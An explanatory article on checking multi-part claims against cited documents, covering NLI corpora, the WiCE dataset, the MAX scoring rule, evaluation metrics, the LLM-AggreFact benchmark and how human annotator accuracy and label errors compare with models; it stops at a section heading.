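# Checking multi-part claims against documents: how models trained on entailment data compare with people

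## The task, the models and the scores

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a document offered as evidence supports a given statement. The statement may come from an encyclopedia, a news summary or a chatbot's answer. It is checked only against the document, so a true statement fails if the document does not support it.

Wikipedia has many multi-part claims that can be checked against documents, because its editors attach citations to individual sentences. One sentence about transport in Montreal states that the city transit company's 747 Shuttle Bus replaced the "Aerobus", which Groupe La Québécoise privately operated. The cited web page reports that the 747 express replaces La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle between the bus station and the airport. *WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to introduce its dataset, usually written WiCE, of Wikipedia sentences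 and the pages they cite. The page supports the claim about the replacement but only part of the claim about the operator. It names La Québécoise but doesn't mention private operation, and the annotators also marked the word "Groupe" as unsupported.

A verifier, meaning any model or person that does this job, must find the two relevant sentences in a long page and recognize that the claim (the sentence under examination) contains two subclaims (the single facts within it). It must then judge both subclaims and combine the results. A verifier that stops at the first match would accept the whole sentence. In WiCE a claim is "supported" if the evidence document backs every subclaim, "not supported" if it backs none, and "partially supported" otherwise, as with the Aerobus sentence.

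Developers of language models need many such verdicts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses. Verifiers score the factuality of text that large language models produce, and they act as reward models, whose verdicts become the number that training pushes a language model to increase. Other researchers have applied entailment models to question-answering systems' answers, automatic summaries and dialogue. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, gives the example of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements per biography.

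Cost matters when choosing a verifier. One way to build one is to give a large language model the document and the claim and ask for a verdict. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the public claim-checking benchmark LLM-AggreFact, using GPT-4 for this could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating the response being checked. The other way is to use a much smaller model trained for a related task. For many years that task was usually natural language inference, for which researchers already had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

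### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, a model receives two texts, a *premise* that is taken as true and a *hypothesis* to be judged against it, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, *contradiction* means that the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, and *neutral* means that the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true or false.

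The standard example comes from the crowd-worker instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this caption, "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction).

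The workers relied on the caption and on what they knew about the world, so entailment here means what a sensible reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. The contradiction label works only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. Tying every pair to a single photo greatly reduced this problem, but it also limited the premises to literal descriptions of visible scenes.

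The resulting corpus, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), contains 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new sentences for each caption, one per label. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label. The label chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer, became the *gold label*, the human verdict that a benchmark treats as correct. About 2% of these pairs had no majority label and were left out of the experiments.

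Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same procedure with a wider range of sources in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises in their corpus, MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The hypotheses can be subtle. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The gold label is neutral, since a person may eat dairy products without being fond of cheese.

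Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset out of concern that models were exploiting accidental patterns in such data. They gave each worker a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a strong NLI model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the successful attempts. After each round the team trained a stronger model on the new examples and started over, for three rounds in all. The test sets contain only examples that the model used in that round got wrong and that human checkers confirmed, whereas the training set also includes examples that the model got right.

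One of the ANLI examples is structured like the Aerobus claim. The passage defines a melee weapon as one for direct hand-to-hand combat, unlike a ranged weapon. The worker's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The passage supports the part about hand-to-hand combat but conflicts with the part about ranged combat, so the correct label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment.

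| Dataset | Where the premises come from | Premise length | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 14.1 words on average | 550,152 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of written and spoken English | 22.3 words on average | 392,702 |
| ANLI | Wikipedia passages, then also news, fiction, speech and how-to texts | 250 to 600 characters in the first round | 162,865 |

Even the first-round ANLI passages are at most about a hundred words long. Bowman and colleagues wanted to test how well a program represents the meaning of sentences, and the two later corpora were harder versions of that test. None of the three teams set out to build a fact-checker. In all three corpora, people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. Kamoi and colleagues consider this a weakness, because sentences invented to be false tend to contain clues in their wording, sometimes in a single word, that real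 errors do not have.

### From a sentence pair to a whole document

The evidence documents in WiCE average about 120 sentences, which is generally far more than an NLI model can take as input. Kamoi and colleagues therefore use a technique known as "stretching", which turns a model for short texts into a checker of long ones without any further training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the evidence document into pieces. A piece is either a single sentence or a *chunk*, a run of consecutive sentences of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
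2. Pair each piece with the claim. The piece takes the role of the premise, and the claim takes the role of the hypothesis.
3. Read off the probability that the model assigns to "entailment" for each pair.
4. Keep the highest of these probabilities as the score of the whole document.
5. Compare that score with a threshold, often 0.5, and accept the claim if the score is above it.

Step 4 is the MAX rule. For a claim *c* and an evidence document *E* made up of pieces *p*, it reads:

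score(*c*, *E*) = max over all *p* in *E* of P(entailment | *c*, *p*)

Using the highest chunk score as the document's score is reasonable enough, because most of a web page has nothing to do with any given claim and one passage that establishes the claim is all the support it needs. If seven chunks score 0.02, 0.05, 0.91, 0.03, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.04, the document scores 0.91 and the verifier accepts the claim. The average would be about 0.17, and the verifier would reject the claim.

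The rule has two built-in weaknesses that affect claims with several parts. Suppose the Montreal page had mentioned the replacement of the Aerobus near the top and its private ownership near the bottom, in different chunks. The page as a whole would support the claim, but neither chunk would entail all of it. A flawless NLI model would correctly label each chunk "neutral", so the maximum score would be low and the verdict would be wrong.

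The other weakness works in the opposite direction, because more pieces give the model more chances to give a high score by mistake. If the model wrongly accepted an irrelevant piece 1% of the time, and its mistakes were independent (a simplification), an unsupported claim would pass in about 7% of documents cut into seven chunks, and in about 70% if the same documents were cut into 120 single sentences. In one experiment, Kamoi and colleagues gave every claim the same number of chunks so that claims with more chunks would not score higher for that reason alone.

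Other checkers vary this method. One version of SummaC, a family of NLI-based tools for finding errors in summaries, keeps the highest score, and another passes all the scores through a small trained layer. *MiniCheck* uses longer chunks, of up to 500 words for its best model. It also takes the highest score across documents, so a claim with several sources passes if any one of them supports it.

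NLI and WiCE each use three labels, but not the same three, so both sets are usually reduced to two. The model's "entailment" becomes "supported", while "neutral" and "contradiction" become "not supported". The human label "partially supported" is merged into "not supported", which puts the Aerobus sentence in the same category as a sentence with no basis in its source. This loses a distinction that matters to an editor, who would want to know which words to fix, but NLI has no label for partial support and its definitions make a half-supported claim neutral.

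### What the scores measure

Although there are only two possible verdicts, the studies use at least five ways to score a verifier, and these can rank the same verifiers in different orders. The WiCE test set illustrates why, since 111 of its 358 claims are supported and 247 are not when partially supported claims are counted as "not supported".

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label. A program that always answers "not supported" is right on 247 of 358 claims, an accuracy of 69%.

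*F1* measures how well a verifier identifies supported claims. It is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of accepted claims that are supported) and *recall* (the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts), so it is low if either one is low. It equals 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of supported claims accepted, *b* the number of unsupported claims accepted and *c* the number of supported claims rejected. The program that always answers "not supported" accepts no claims, so its F1 is 0.

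*Macro F1*, which Seo and colleagues use, is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. *Balanced accuracy*, which LLM-AggreFact uses, is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. A program that always answers "not supported" accepts 0% of supported claims and rejects 100% of unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

The table below gives these measures on the WiCE test set for two programs that never read the document and for a hypothetical verifier that accepts 80 of the 111 supported claims and wrongly accepts 50 of the other 247. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

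| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not supported" | 69.0 | 0 | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| Always "supported" | 31.0 | 47.3 | 23.7 | 50.0 |
| Invented verifier | 77.4 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 75.9 |

An accuracy of 77% is only eight points better than a program would get by rejecting every claim without reading it. Accepting every claim earns an F1 score of 47. Of the three measures, only balanced accuracy gives both strategies the same score whatever the mix of claims. This is a considerable advantage for a benchmark such as LLM-AggreFact, whose component datasets range from 10% to 77% unsupported claims.

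F1 also makes it hard to compare whole claims with subclaims. Kamoi and colleagues list a baseline called "majority label", whose figures are those of a program that accepts everything. Its F1 is 49.6 on claims and 71.6 on subclaims, only because about a third of the claims in the development set (the portion reserved for tuning) are supported, against 56% of the subclaims. An F1 of 70 is therefore a fair result on claims but below the baseline on subclaims. When a model scores much higher on subclaims, some of the gain may come from their larger share of supported examples.

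The last measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported claim, with ties counted as half. The WiCE test set has 111 × 247, or 27,417, such pairs. A verifier that scores the supported claim higher in 21,934 of them has an AUROC of 80, and one that gives every claim the same score has an AUROC of 50.

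A high AUROC does not guarantee good verdicts. A model that assigns 0.4 to every supported claim and 0.1 to every other claim ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 100, but at a threshold of 0.5 it rejects every claim and its F1 is 0. Moving the threshold to 0.3 would fix this, but finding that value requires labelled examples from the same kind of data. The choice of threshold has a large effect on some real systems. In the tests reported in *MiniCheck*, the SummaC version with the trained layer averaged a balanced accuracy of 71.3 with a separate threshold for each dataset and 62.1 with one fixed threshold.

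## How test sets of real claims were built

NLI corpora were cheap to label because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance. Real claims come without labels, so to build a test set from them, researchers must find a document for each claim and pay people to read it and label the claim. The researchers' choices affect how hard the test is.

### Building WiCE

Kamoi and colleagues started from Wikipedia sentences that an earlier project, SIDE, had collected for research on citations. They used the August 2019 versions of Wikipedia and of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and retrieved the one or two pages that each sentence cited. A program extracted the text of each page and split it into sentences. The team kept stray lines that the program had left in, such as "Click for more", because a verifier in real use would have to handle them too.

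GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then split each Wikipedia sentence into subclaims. Its prompt contained six worked examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts". It split the sentence about the Montreal shuttle into the two subclaims described earlier. People checked the splits for the development and test sets and found mistakes in 8.6% of claims, which the team corrected.

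Next came the labels. The team recruited 23 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had passed a test with some deliberately difficult examples, and paid them $0.75 per claim for about five minutes' work. The worker saw the cited page as a list of numbered sentences, next to the claim, the Wikipedia text just before it, and the subclaims. For each subclaim, the worker did the following:

1. Choose between "supported" and "partially supported / not supported".
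2. Mark the sentences of the page that back the subclaim, if there are any.
3. If the subclaim lacks full support, highlight the words that the page does not back.

A subclaim with every word highlighted counts as "not supported", and one with only some words highlighted counts as "partially supported".

Five workers judged each subclaim in the development and test sets, three judged each one in the training set, and the team used the majority label. If two of the five chose "partially supported" and two chose "not supported", the team used "partially supported". After any other tie it discarded the whole claim, which removed 12.5% of the development claims, including many of the cases on which readers disagreed most. A page may give the same date in several places, so the team kept the sentences marked by every worker who had chosen the final label, and treats each worker's selection as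 a correct answer.

Annotators did not label whole claims directly. Each claim's label follows from the labels of its subclaims, and a claim counts as "supported" only if every subclaim does. A claim with five supported subclaims and one partially supported subclaim is therefore "partially supported", and it becomes "not supported" when researchers reduce the labels to two. Claims average 27 tokens, and a single unsupported word can decide the label of the whole claim.

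| | Claims | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,260 | 3,470 |
| Development set | 349 | 949 |
| Test set | 358 | 958 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.4 | 12.1 |
| Average number of supporting sentences | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Supported (development set) | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Partially supported (development set) | 54.7% | 18.2% |
| Not supported (development set) | 12.3% | 25.9% |

Kamoi and colleagues report an average of 3.0 subclaims per claim, although the counts in the table imply an average closer to 2.7. When a page supports a claim at least partly, the evidence is on average about three sentences out of 120.

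More than half of the claims in the development set are partially supported, but the subclaims of one sentence still tend to be supported or unsupported together. If each subclaim independently had a 55.8% chance of support, 31% of two-part claims and 17% of three-part claims would be fully supported. The actual share across claims of all sizes is 33%.

### Inference and natural errors

Kamoi and colleagues compared WiCE with two earlier fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. FEVER's annotators each received a random sentence from Wikipedia and wrote single-fact claims based on it. They then made altered versions, some of which Wikipedia no longer supported. According to *FEVER* (2018), which introduced the dataset, the claims average 9.4 tokens, about a third of the length of a WiCE claim. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition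 that used the data, reports a total of 185,445 claims. People checked them against the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles and labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. VitaminC's claims are also written for the dataset, and many concern quantities.

The team drew 50 claims at random from each of the FEVER, VitaminC and WiCE development sets and sorted them by what a reader must do to confirm them. It used only entailed claims from FEVER and VitaminC, and only fully or partially supported claims from WiCE. It put any claim that fit several categories into the hardest one.

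| What the reader must do | FEVER | VitaminC | WiCE subclaims | WiCE claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find nearly the same words | 10% | 20% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Find nearly the same words and resolve pronouns or omissions | 28% | 14% | 14.2% | 4% |
| Recognize a simple paraphrase | 34% | 24% | 26.0% | 16% |
| Calculate or compare numbers | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw an inference | 24% | 8% | 52.8% | 68% |
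| Use background knowledge | 2% | 0% | 3.1% | 8% |
| (Annotation mistake) | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The inferences differ in difficulty. A typical inference in FEVER is that Wilhelmina Slater is a person, given a sentence that describes her as a fictional character in the television series *Ugly Betty*. One WiCE claim states that a woman was the only member of a Washington health board to vote against a pay raise for its chief executive. The cited article, shown in slides by Kamoi and colleagues, reports that all the board members present except one voted for the raise, and then that Teresa Mosqueda voted against it, so a reader has to combine the two statements. Another claim, that United beat Arsenal 5–4, requires background knowledge because the match report calls the winners the "Busby Babes", a nickname for a Manchester United team.

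With samples this small, the 68% (34 claims) has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The gap to FEVER's 24% and VitaminC's 8% is far larger than that, but part of it comes from the sorting rule, since a claim with three parts has three chances to land in a hard category. WiCE's subclaims are closer in kind to FEVER's single-fact claims, and 53% of them need an inference, still more than twice FEVER's share. The team was also classifying its own dataset, from which it had already removed many easy claims.

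The unsupported claims differ as well. In FEVER, annotators made many of them by deliberately changing a fact. In DocNLI, an NLI dataset with long premises, a program made many of the negative examples, for instance by replacing words. In WiCE, they are sentences that Wikipedia's editors wrote in earnest. An average of 3.3 out of 13 tokens lack support in a partially supported subclaim, often because the editor included a detail that the cited page leaves out. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of these unsupported claims are true.

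Added details are hard to catch. When an annotator changes a fact on purpose, the new version often conflicts with the evidence, and a model can learn to look for the conflict. An added detail doesn't conflict with the evidence, so the verifier has to notice that the evidence never mentions it. Counting shared words doesn't help much either. The team found that the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in its evidence was similar for all three labels, especially among subclaims.

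### What the filters removed

Only 16.3% of the original sentences made it through the selection process. For the development set, the steps were as follows.

| Reason for removal | Sentences removed | Sentences left |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting set) | | 4,545 |
| Wikipedia page missing, or sentence in a bulleted list | 640 | 3,905 |
| Three or more citations, or a citation in the wrong place | 1,328 | 2,577 |
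| Cited page missing from the archive or unreadable | 916 | 1,661 |
| Only one subclaim, or more than six | 318 | 1,343 |
| An NLI model accepted every subclaim | 604 | 739 |

Most of the losses had technical causes with no obvious link to difficulty. In the last two steps, though, the team filtered claims by how many parts they had. It wanted complex claims, so it dropped those that GPT-3.5 couldn't split. It also dropped claims with more than six parts because they were usually just lists of examples.

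The final step used RoBERTa-Large, a fairly small model, trained on DocNLI. The model checked each subclaim against every chunk of the cited page, and a subclaim passed if the model judged that at least one chunk entailed it. Kamoi and colleagues removed a claim as trivial if all its subclaims passed, which eliminated 45% of the claims remaining at that point. They deliberately chose a weaker model so that the claims they kept would not be unfairly hard for larger models such as T5-3B, the main model in their experiments.

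The choice still shaped the dataset. Nobody labelled the 604 removed claims, so the effect can only be estimated roughly. If the model was right about all of them and 33% of the 739 remaining claims were fully supported, then about 63% of the 1,343 multi-part claims were fully supported before the filter. If the model was right about only three quarters of the removed claims, the share was about 52%. Either way, the filter made fully supported claims much rarer.

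The filter also changed which supported claims remained. Each of them contains at least one subclaim that the filter model failed to recognize as supported, apart from any whose subclaims the team corrected later. Under the same rule, that model would reject practically every claim in the test set. It would be right about the 247 unsupported claims and wrong about the 111 supported ones, for an accuracy of 69%, the same as the program that never reads the document. Other NLI-trained models that score a page chunk by chunk work in much the same way and probably make some of the same mistakes, which people have no particular reason to make. Some of the gap between such models and people on WiCE therefore comes from how the team chose the claims, and the same models would probably do better on a random sample of Wikipedia's citations.

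The labels also don't give an error rate for Wikipedia. Two thirds of the development claims lack full support, but the team had already removed simple sentences and those that a model could easily confirm. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) looked at more ordinary material. They took 1,485 Wikipedia biographies and split every sentence that cited a publicly accessible source into single facts. The language model GPT-4o-mini then judged each fact. In an earlier trial on 160 facts, it had agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. About 27% of the facts in the main text of the articles had no support in the accessible sources.

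This is close to the 26% of WiCE subclaims labeled "not supported", but the match may be a coincidence. Walden and colleagues covered only biographies, applied no filter for difficulty, and counted any degree of positive support as support. Their figure is also not a rate of false statements, because many of the biographies rely on books and paywalled articles that the researchers could not check. A fact from such a source counts as unsupported if the accessible pages don't mention it.

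### LLM-AggreFact

WiCE covers one kind of writing, while LLM-AggreFact covers many more because its builders pooled datasets that other teams had already labelled. It began with ten datasets, and the maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each example has one or more documents, a claim and a yes-or-no label. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, a report on their company's commercial claim checker, list the exact number of supported and unsupported claims in each test set.

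| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Text that language models wrote from source material | 16,371 | 8% |
| ExpertQA | Answers by six AI systems to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Language models' answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning about factual questions | 1,710 | 77% |
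| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from language models' answers to search queries | 1,566 | 76% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers by four AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of media interviews | 726 | 24% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles, several sentences long | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 558 | 49% |
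| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% |

WiCE is the only dataset in LLM-AggreFact with claims that people wrote. Its builders wanted mistakes that models make by themselves, so they left out HaluEval and SummEdits, in which researchers had instructed a model to make errors. They also rejected FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies with human labels, because its annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a verifier would receive. LLM-AggreFact's web page attributes all the labels to expert annotators, but this isn't quite accurate for WiCE, whose labels come from Mechanical Turk workers.

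The datasets also vary in document length and in the number of facts per claim. *MiniCheck* reports average document lengths of about 100 words for FactCheck-GPT and REVEAL, 1,683 for WiCE and 1,841 for ClaimVerify. FactCheck-GPT's claims are single facts by design, while most of the other datasets have two to four facts per claim. A verifier's average score over all eleven datasets is therefore a loose guide to how well it checks multi-part claims against long documents.

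The leaderboard scores a verifier by taking the plain average of its balanced accuracy on eleven datasets, without adjusting the threshold for each dataset. RAGTruth supplies 56% of the 29,320 claims and WiCE about 1%, but each determines one eleventh of the final score. Within a dataset, each claim with the rarer label counts for more. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a wrong verdict on one of them lowers the verifier's score by 0.88 points on that dataset and 0.08 points overall. A wrong verdict on one of RAGTruth's 15,102 supported claims lowers the overall score by about 0.0003 points.

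Many claims are also hard to interpret alone. WiCE's annotators could read the text before each claim, but a verifier on the leaderboard gets only the claim and its documents. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims so that a reader could understand them without context, changing 39% of those in WiCE and 57% of those in LFQA. Seo and colleagues, who used the same eleven datasets and three others, discarded about 42% of the examples because a language model judged the statement unclear or impossible to verify as written. One such statement begins with "This" but doesn't indicate what the word refers to. The missing context may make little practical difference for WiCE. When Kamoi and colleagues gave their models the text around each claim, the results didn't improve, probably because the cited page is already about the same person or event.

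Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined what kind of reasoning the benchmark requires. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the 30,400 development claims and explain its reasoning, and sorted the explanations into six types. Most involved only finding a passage that matches the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much less common overall, although about half of the AggreFact-CNN cases required it. WiCE and FactCheck-GPT stood out for claims that go beyond their source or that the source supports only by implication.

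The share of easy cases in this analysis is probably too high, because Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 explanations that led to the correct label. This excluded the fifth of the benchmark that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. The WiCE team did the opposite and removed the claims that were easy for a model.

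## How accurate human verifiers are

To find out how often a single careful reading would match WiCE's gold labels, Kamoi and colleagues labeled 50 random claims from the test set themselves. They judged each subclaim against the cited page, then combined their verdicts using the same rule that had produced the gold labels. Their scores serve as WiCE's human baseline, for comparison with models tested in the same way.

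| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claims | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Subclaims | 94.4 | 94.4 |

These figures measure agreement with the majority verdict of five Mechanical Turk workers. A different verdict from the team counted as an error even if the team had read the page more carefully.

An accuracy of 92.0% on 50 claims means 46 right and 4 wrong. F1 is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of supported claims correctly accepted and *b* and *c* are the numbers of each kind of error. Since *b* and *c* add up to 4, an F1 of 83.3 means that *a* is 10. The team therefore correctly accepted 10 supported claims, correctly rejected 36 unsupported ones, and made 4 mistakes of unknown kind. A program that rejects everything would have scored between 72% and 80% on the same claims, 12 to 20 points below the team. The team's balanced accuracy could be from 85.7 (if all four mistakes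 were supported claims that it rejected) to 95.0 (if all four were unsupported claims that it accepted).

The team also marked the sentences that back each claim. Its selections had an F1 of 90.9 for whole claims and 91.6 for subclaims, measured against the worker's selection they matched best. People can evidently find two or three relevant sentences among 120 most of the time.

### How much 50 claims can show

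A different random sample of 50 claims would have given a somewhat different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value for about 95% of samples. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96. For 46 correct out of 50, it runs from about 81% to 97%. The baseline is therefore compatible with readers who get one claim in five wrong and with readers who get one in thirty wrong.

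F1 is even less certain because its formula leaves out the 36 correct rejections. It depends on only 14 claims, the 10 correct acceptances and the 4 mistakes. One more mistake on a supported claim would have lowered it to 78.3, and one fewer would have raised it to 88.0. Calculating the same kind of interval for 10 out of 14 and converting it to F1 gives a range of roughly 62 to 94.

The subclaim figure is based on more verdicts. At the test set's average of 2.7 subclaims per claim, 50 claims contain about 134, so an accuracy of 94.4% means seven or eight mistakes, with an interval of about 89% to 97%. The true range is probably wider, since subclaims of one sentence share a page and a reader who misunderstands the page may get several wrong. The seven or eight subclaim mistakes led to only four wrong claim verdicts. Two mistakes in the same sentence can make only one claim verdict wrong,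 and a mistake on one part doesn't change the two-way verdict if another part is unsupported anyway.

### Reasons the baseline may be too high

The judges had designed the task, written the definitions and chosen the difficult examples that workers had to pass, so they knew better than anyone how the dataset treats a missing first name or a loosely worded date. An equally careful reader with only the written instructions would probably score lower. The judges also checked each claim one subclaim at a time, using splits that people had already corrected, whereas a model tested on whole claims gets the undivided sentence.

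The team had also discarded claims with an unresolved tie, which removed some of the most disputed ones from the dataset. Each discarded claim contained a subclaim that two of the five qualified workers had judged fully supported by the page, while the other three had divided their votes between the other two labels.

Nobody can measure accuracy on claims that have no gold label, but a hypothetical example shows how much discarding them could raise measured accuracy. If a careful reader is right on 92% of the remaining claims and would match any label given to the discarded 12.5% only half the time, that reader's accuracy on the full set would be about 87%.

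### How often annotators agree

Kamoi and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for the workers' labels on the development set. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, and it can handle any number of annotators. It is defined as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators who judged the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were dealt out to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

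Chance agreement matters because some labels are much more common than others. Two labels drawn at random from the development set's subclaims would match about 41% of the time (0.558² + 0.182² + 0.259²), so *D*ₑ is about 0.59. An alpha of 0.62 implies *D*ₒ is about 0.22, meaning two workers who judged the same subclaim gave the same label roughly 78% of the time. This is an approximation because it uses the final labels instead of the individual votes and assumes every mismatch counts equally.

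Kamoi and colleagues call this level of agreement reasonable, but it is on the low side by a common rule of thumb. Researchers often want an alpha of 0.8 and accept values down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. Working conditions may have lowered agreement. The workers' five minutes per claim is roughly how long an ordinary reader needs to read a cited page once, before judging any subclaims. The team aimed to pay $15 an hour, but the work took longer than expected and the actual rate was about $9.

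Workers who agreed on a label did not always agree on the reasons for it. All the workers who chose the winning label marked exactly the same sentences as evidence for 56.1% of supported subclaims and 34.4% of partially supported ones. Some of these differences are harmless, because a page may state a fact twice. Differences over which words lack support are less likely to be harmless. For 25.3% of the partially supported subclaims in the development set, at least one worker's highlighting differed from the pooled selection by more than three tokens, and the team left those subclaims out of its data on unsupported words.

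### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If people disagree this often, some gold labels must be wrong, and a careful reader will be marked wrong on those examples. Seo and colleagues looked for such labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Eleven of these make up LLM-AggreFact. The others were SciFact, whose claims concern scientific findings; Hover, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, which includes tables and other structured documents. The sample had about as many supported as unsupported examples.

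Reading all of them would have taken too long, so the team used language models to find the suspicious ones:

1. Four large language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the examples, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, examined the dissenting explanations in three separate checks: whether they covered every part of the statement, whether they led logically to the verdict, and whether each step was justified. Only the examples with an explanation that passed all three checks went forward, which left 344.
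3. Two members of the team read each of the 344 examples, at about four minutes apiece. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was open to debate.
4. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label was wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, the model was wrong. The remaining examples counted as ambiguous, after a second look at disagreements that might have been slips.

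| Outcome | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model disagreed with the human label and gave a coherent reason, it was clearly wrong only one time in five. In nearly half of those 68 errors, it had missed a detail of the statement. The two readers' first-round answers matched on only 52.4% of the 344 examples, though these were a selection of the hardest ones.

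The ambiguous examples fall into four main groups.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or only hints at the fact | 37.7% | The document refers to a photographer as Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reasonable meaning | 29.6% | A betting company calls its offensive tweet a joke and says it meant no offense, and the statement has it apologizing |
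| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact that the document leaves out | 20.1% | The reader must know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000 |

Another 2.5% fit none of these groups. WiCE contains similar cases. A different reader could reasonably have accepted the word "Groupe" in the Montreal claim, and the "Busby Babes" claim depends on a nickname.

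Written definitions settle some of these cases, but different teams write different ones. In *VeriTrail*, a paper on tracing errors in machine-written text, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) count a claim as fully supported only if a careful reader would infer it without outside knowledge. The Busby Babes claim fails under that rule. The paper also allows "inconclusive" for ambiguous or contradictory sources, a verdict WiCE's annotators could not give. Verifiers may also lack the documents they need. When Metropolitansky and Larson had people label claims drawn from a large collection of news articles, the nine or ten articles linked to each story were enough to settle 87% of the claims. The other 13% required more articles, so someone who had read only the linked ones could not have judged them properly.

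Seo and colleagues sampled 100 WiCE claims, half of them supported, and found 10 ambiguous. With a sample of that size, the true share could be between about 6% and 17%. The claims had all been through the five-person vote, so majority voting evidently leaves a good deal of ambiguity.

AggreFact-CNN changed much more. Its sample began with 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries and ended with 62 and 21, so roughly a third of the "unsupported" labels were wrong. Across all 14 benchmarks, the number of unsupported examples fell by about a fifth, while supported ones rose slightly even though the team had removed the ambiguous cases. The original annotators had missed existing support more often than they had marked unsupported claims as supported. This is an easy mistake with long documents, because a reader who misses one sentence will conclude that the fact isn't there.

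Seo and colleagues warn that the percentages are not error rates for the original benchmarks. They had discarded statements that looked unverifiable, which lowers the count of ambiguous cases, and balanced the labels. The method also misses every mistake that all four models shared with the human annotators. On the other hand, the readers saw a model's argument before giving their verdict, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT when unsure, so the models may have swayed some of their verdicts.

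Even so, label errors at this rate change how the WiCE baseline should be read. If 6.7% of the WiCE labels were wrong, a reader who made no mistakes would be expected to be marked wrong on three or four of 50 claims, and Kamoi and colleagues were marked wrong on four.

### Rankings before and after the corrections

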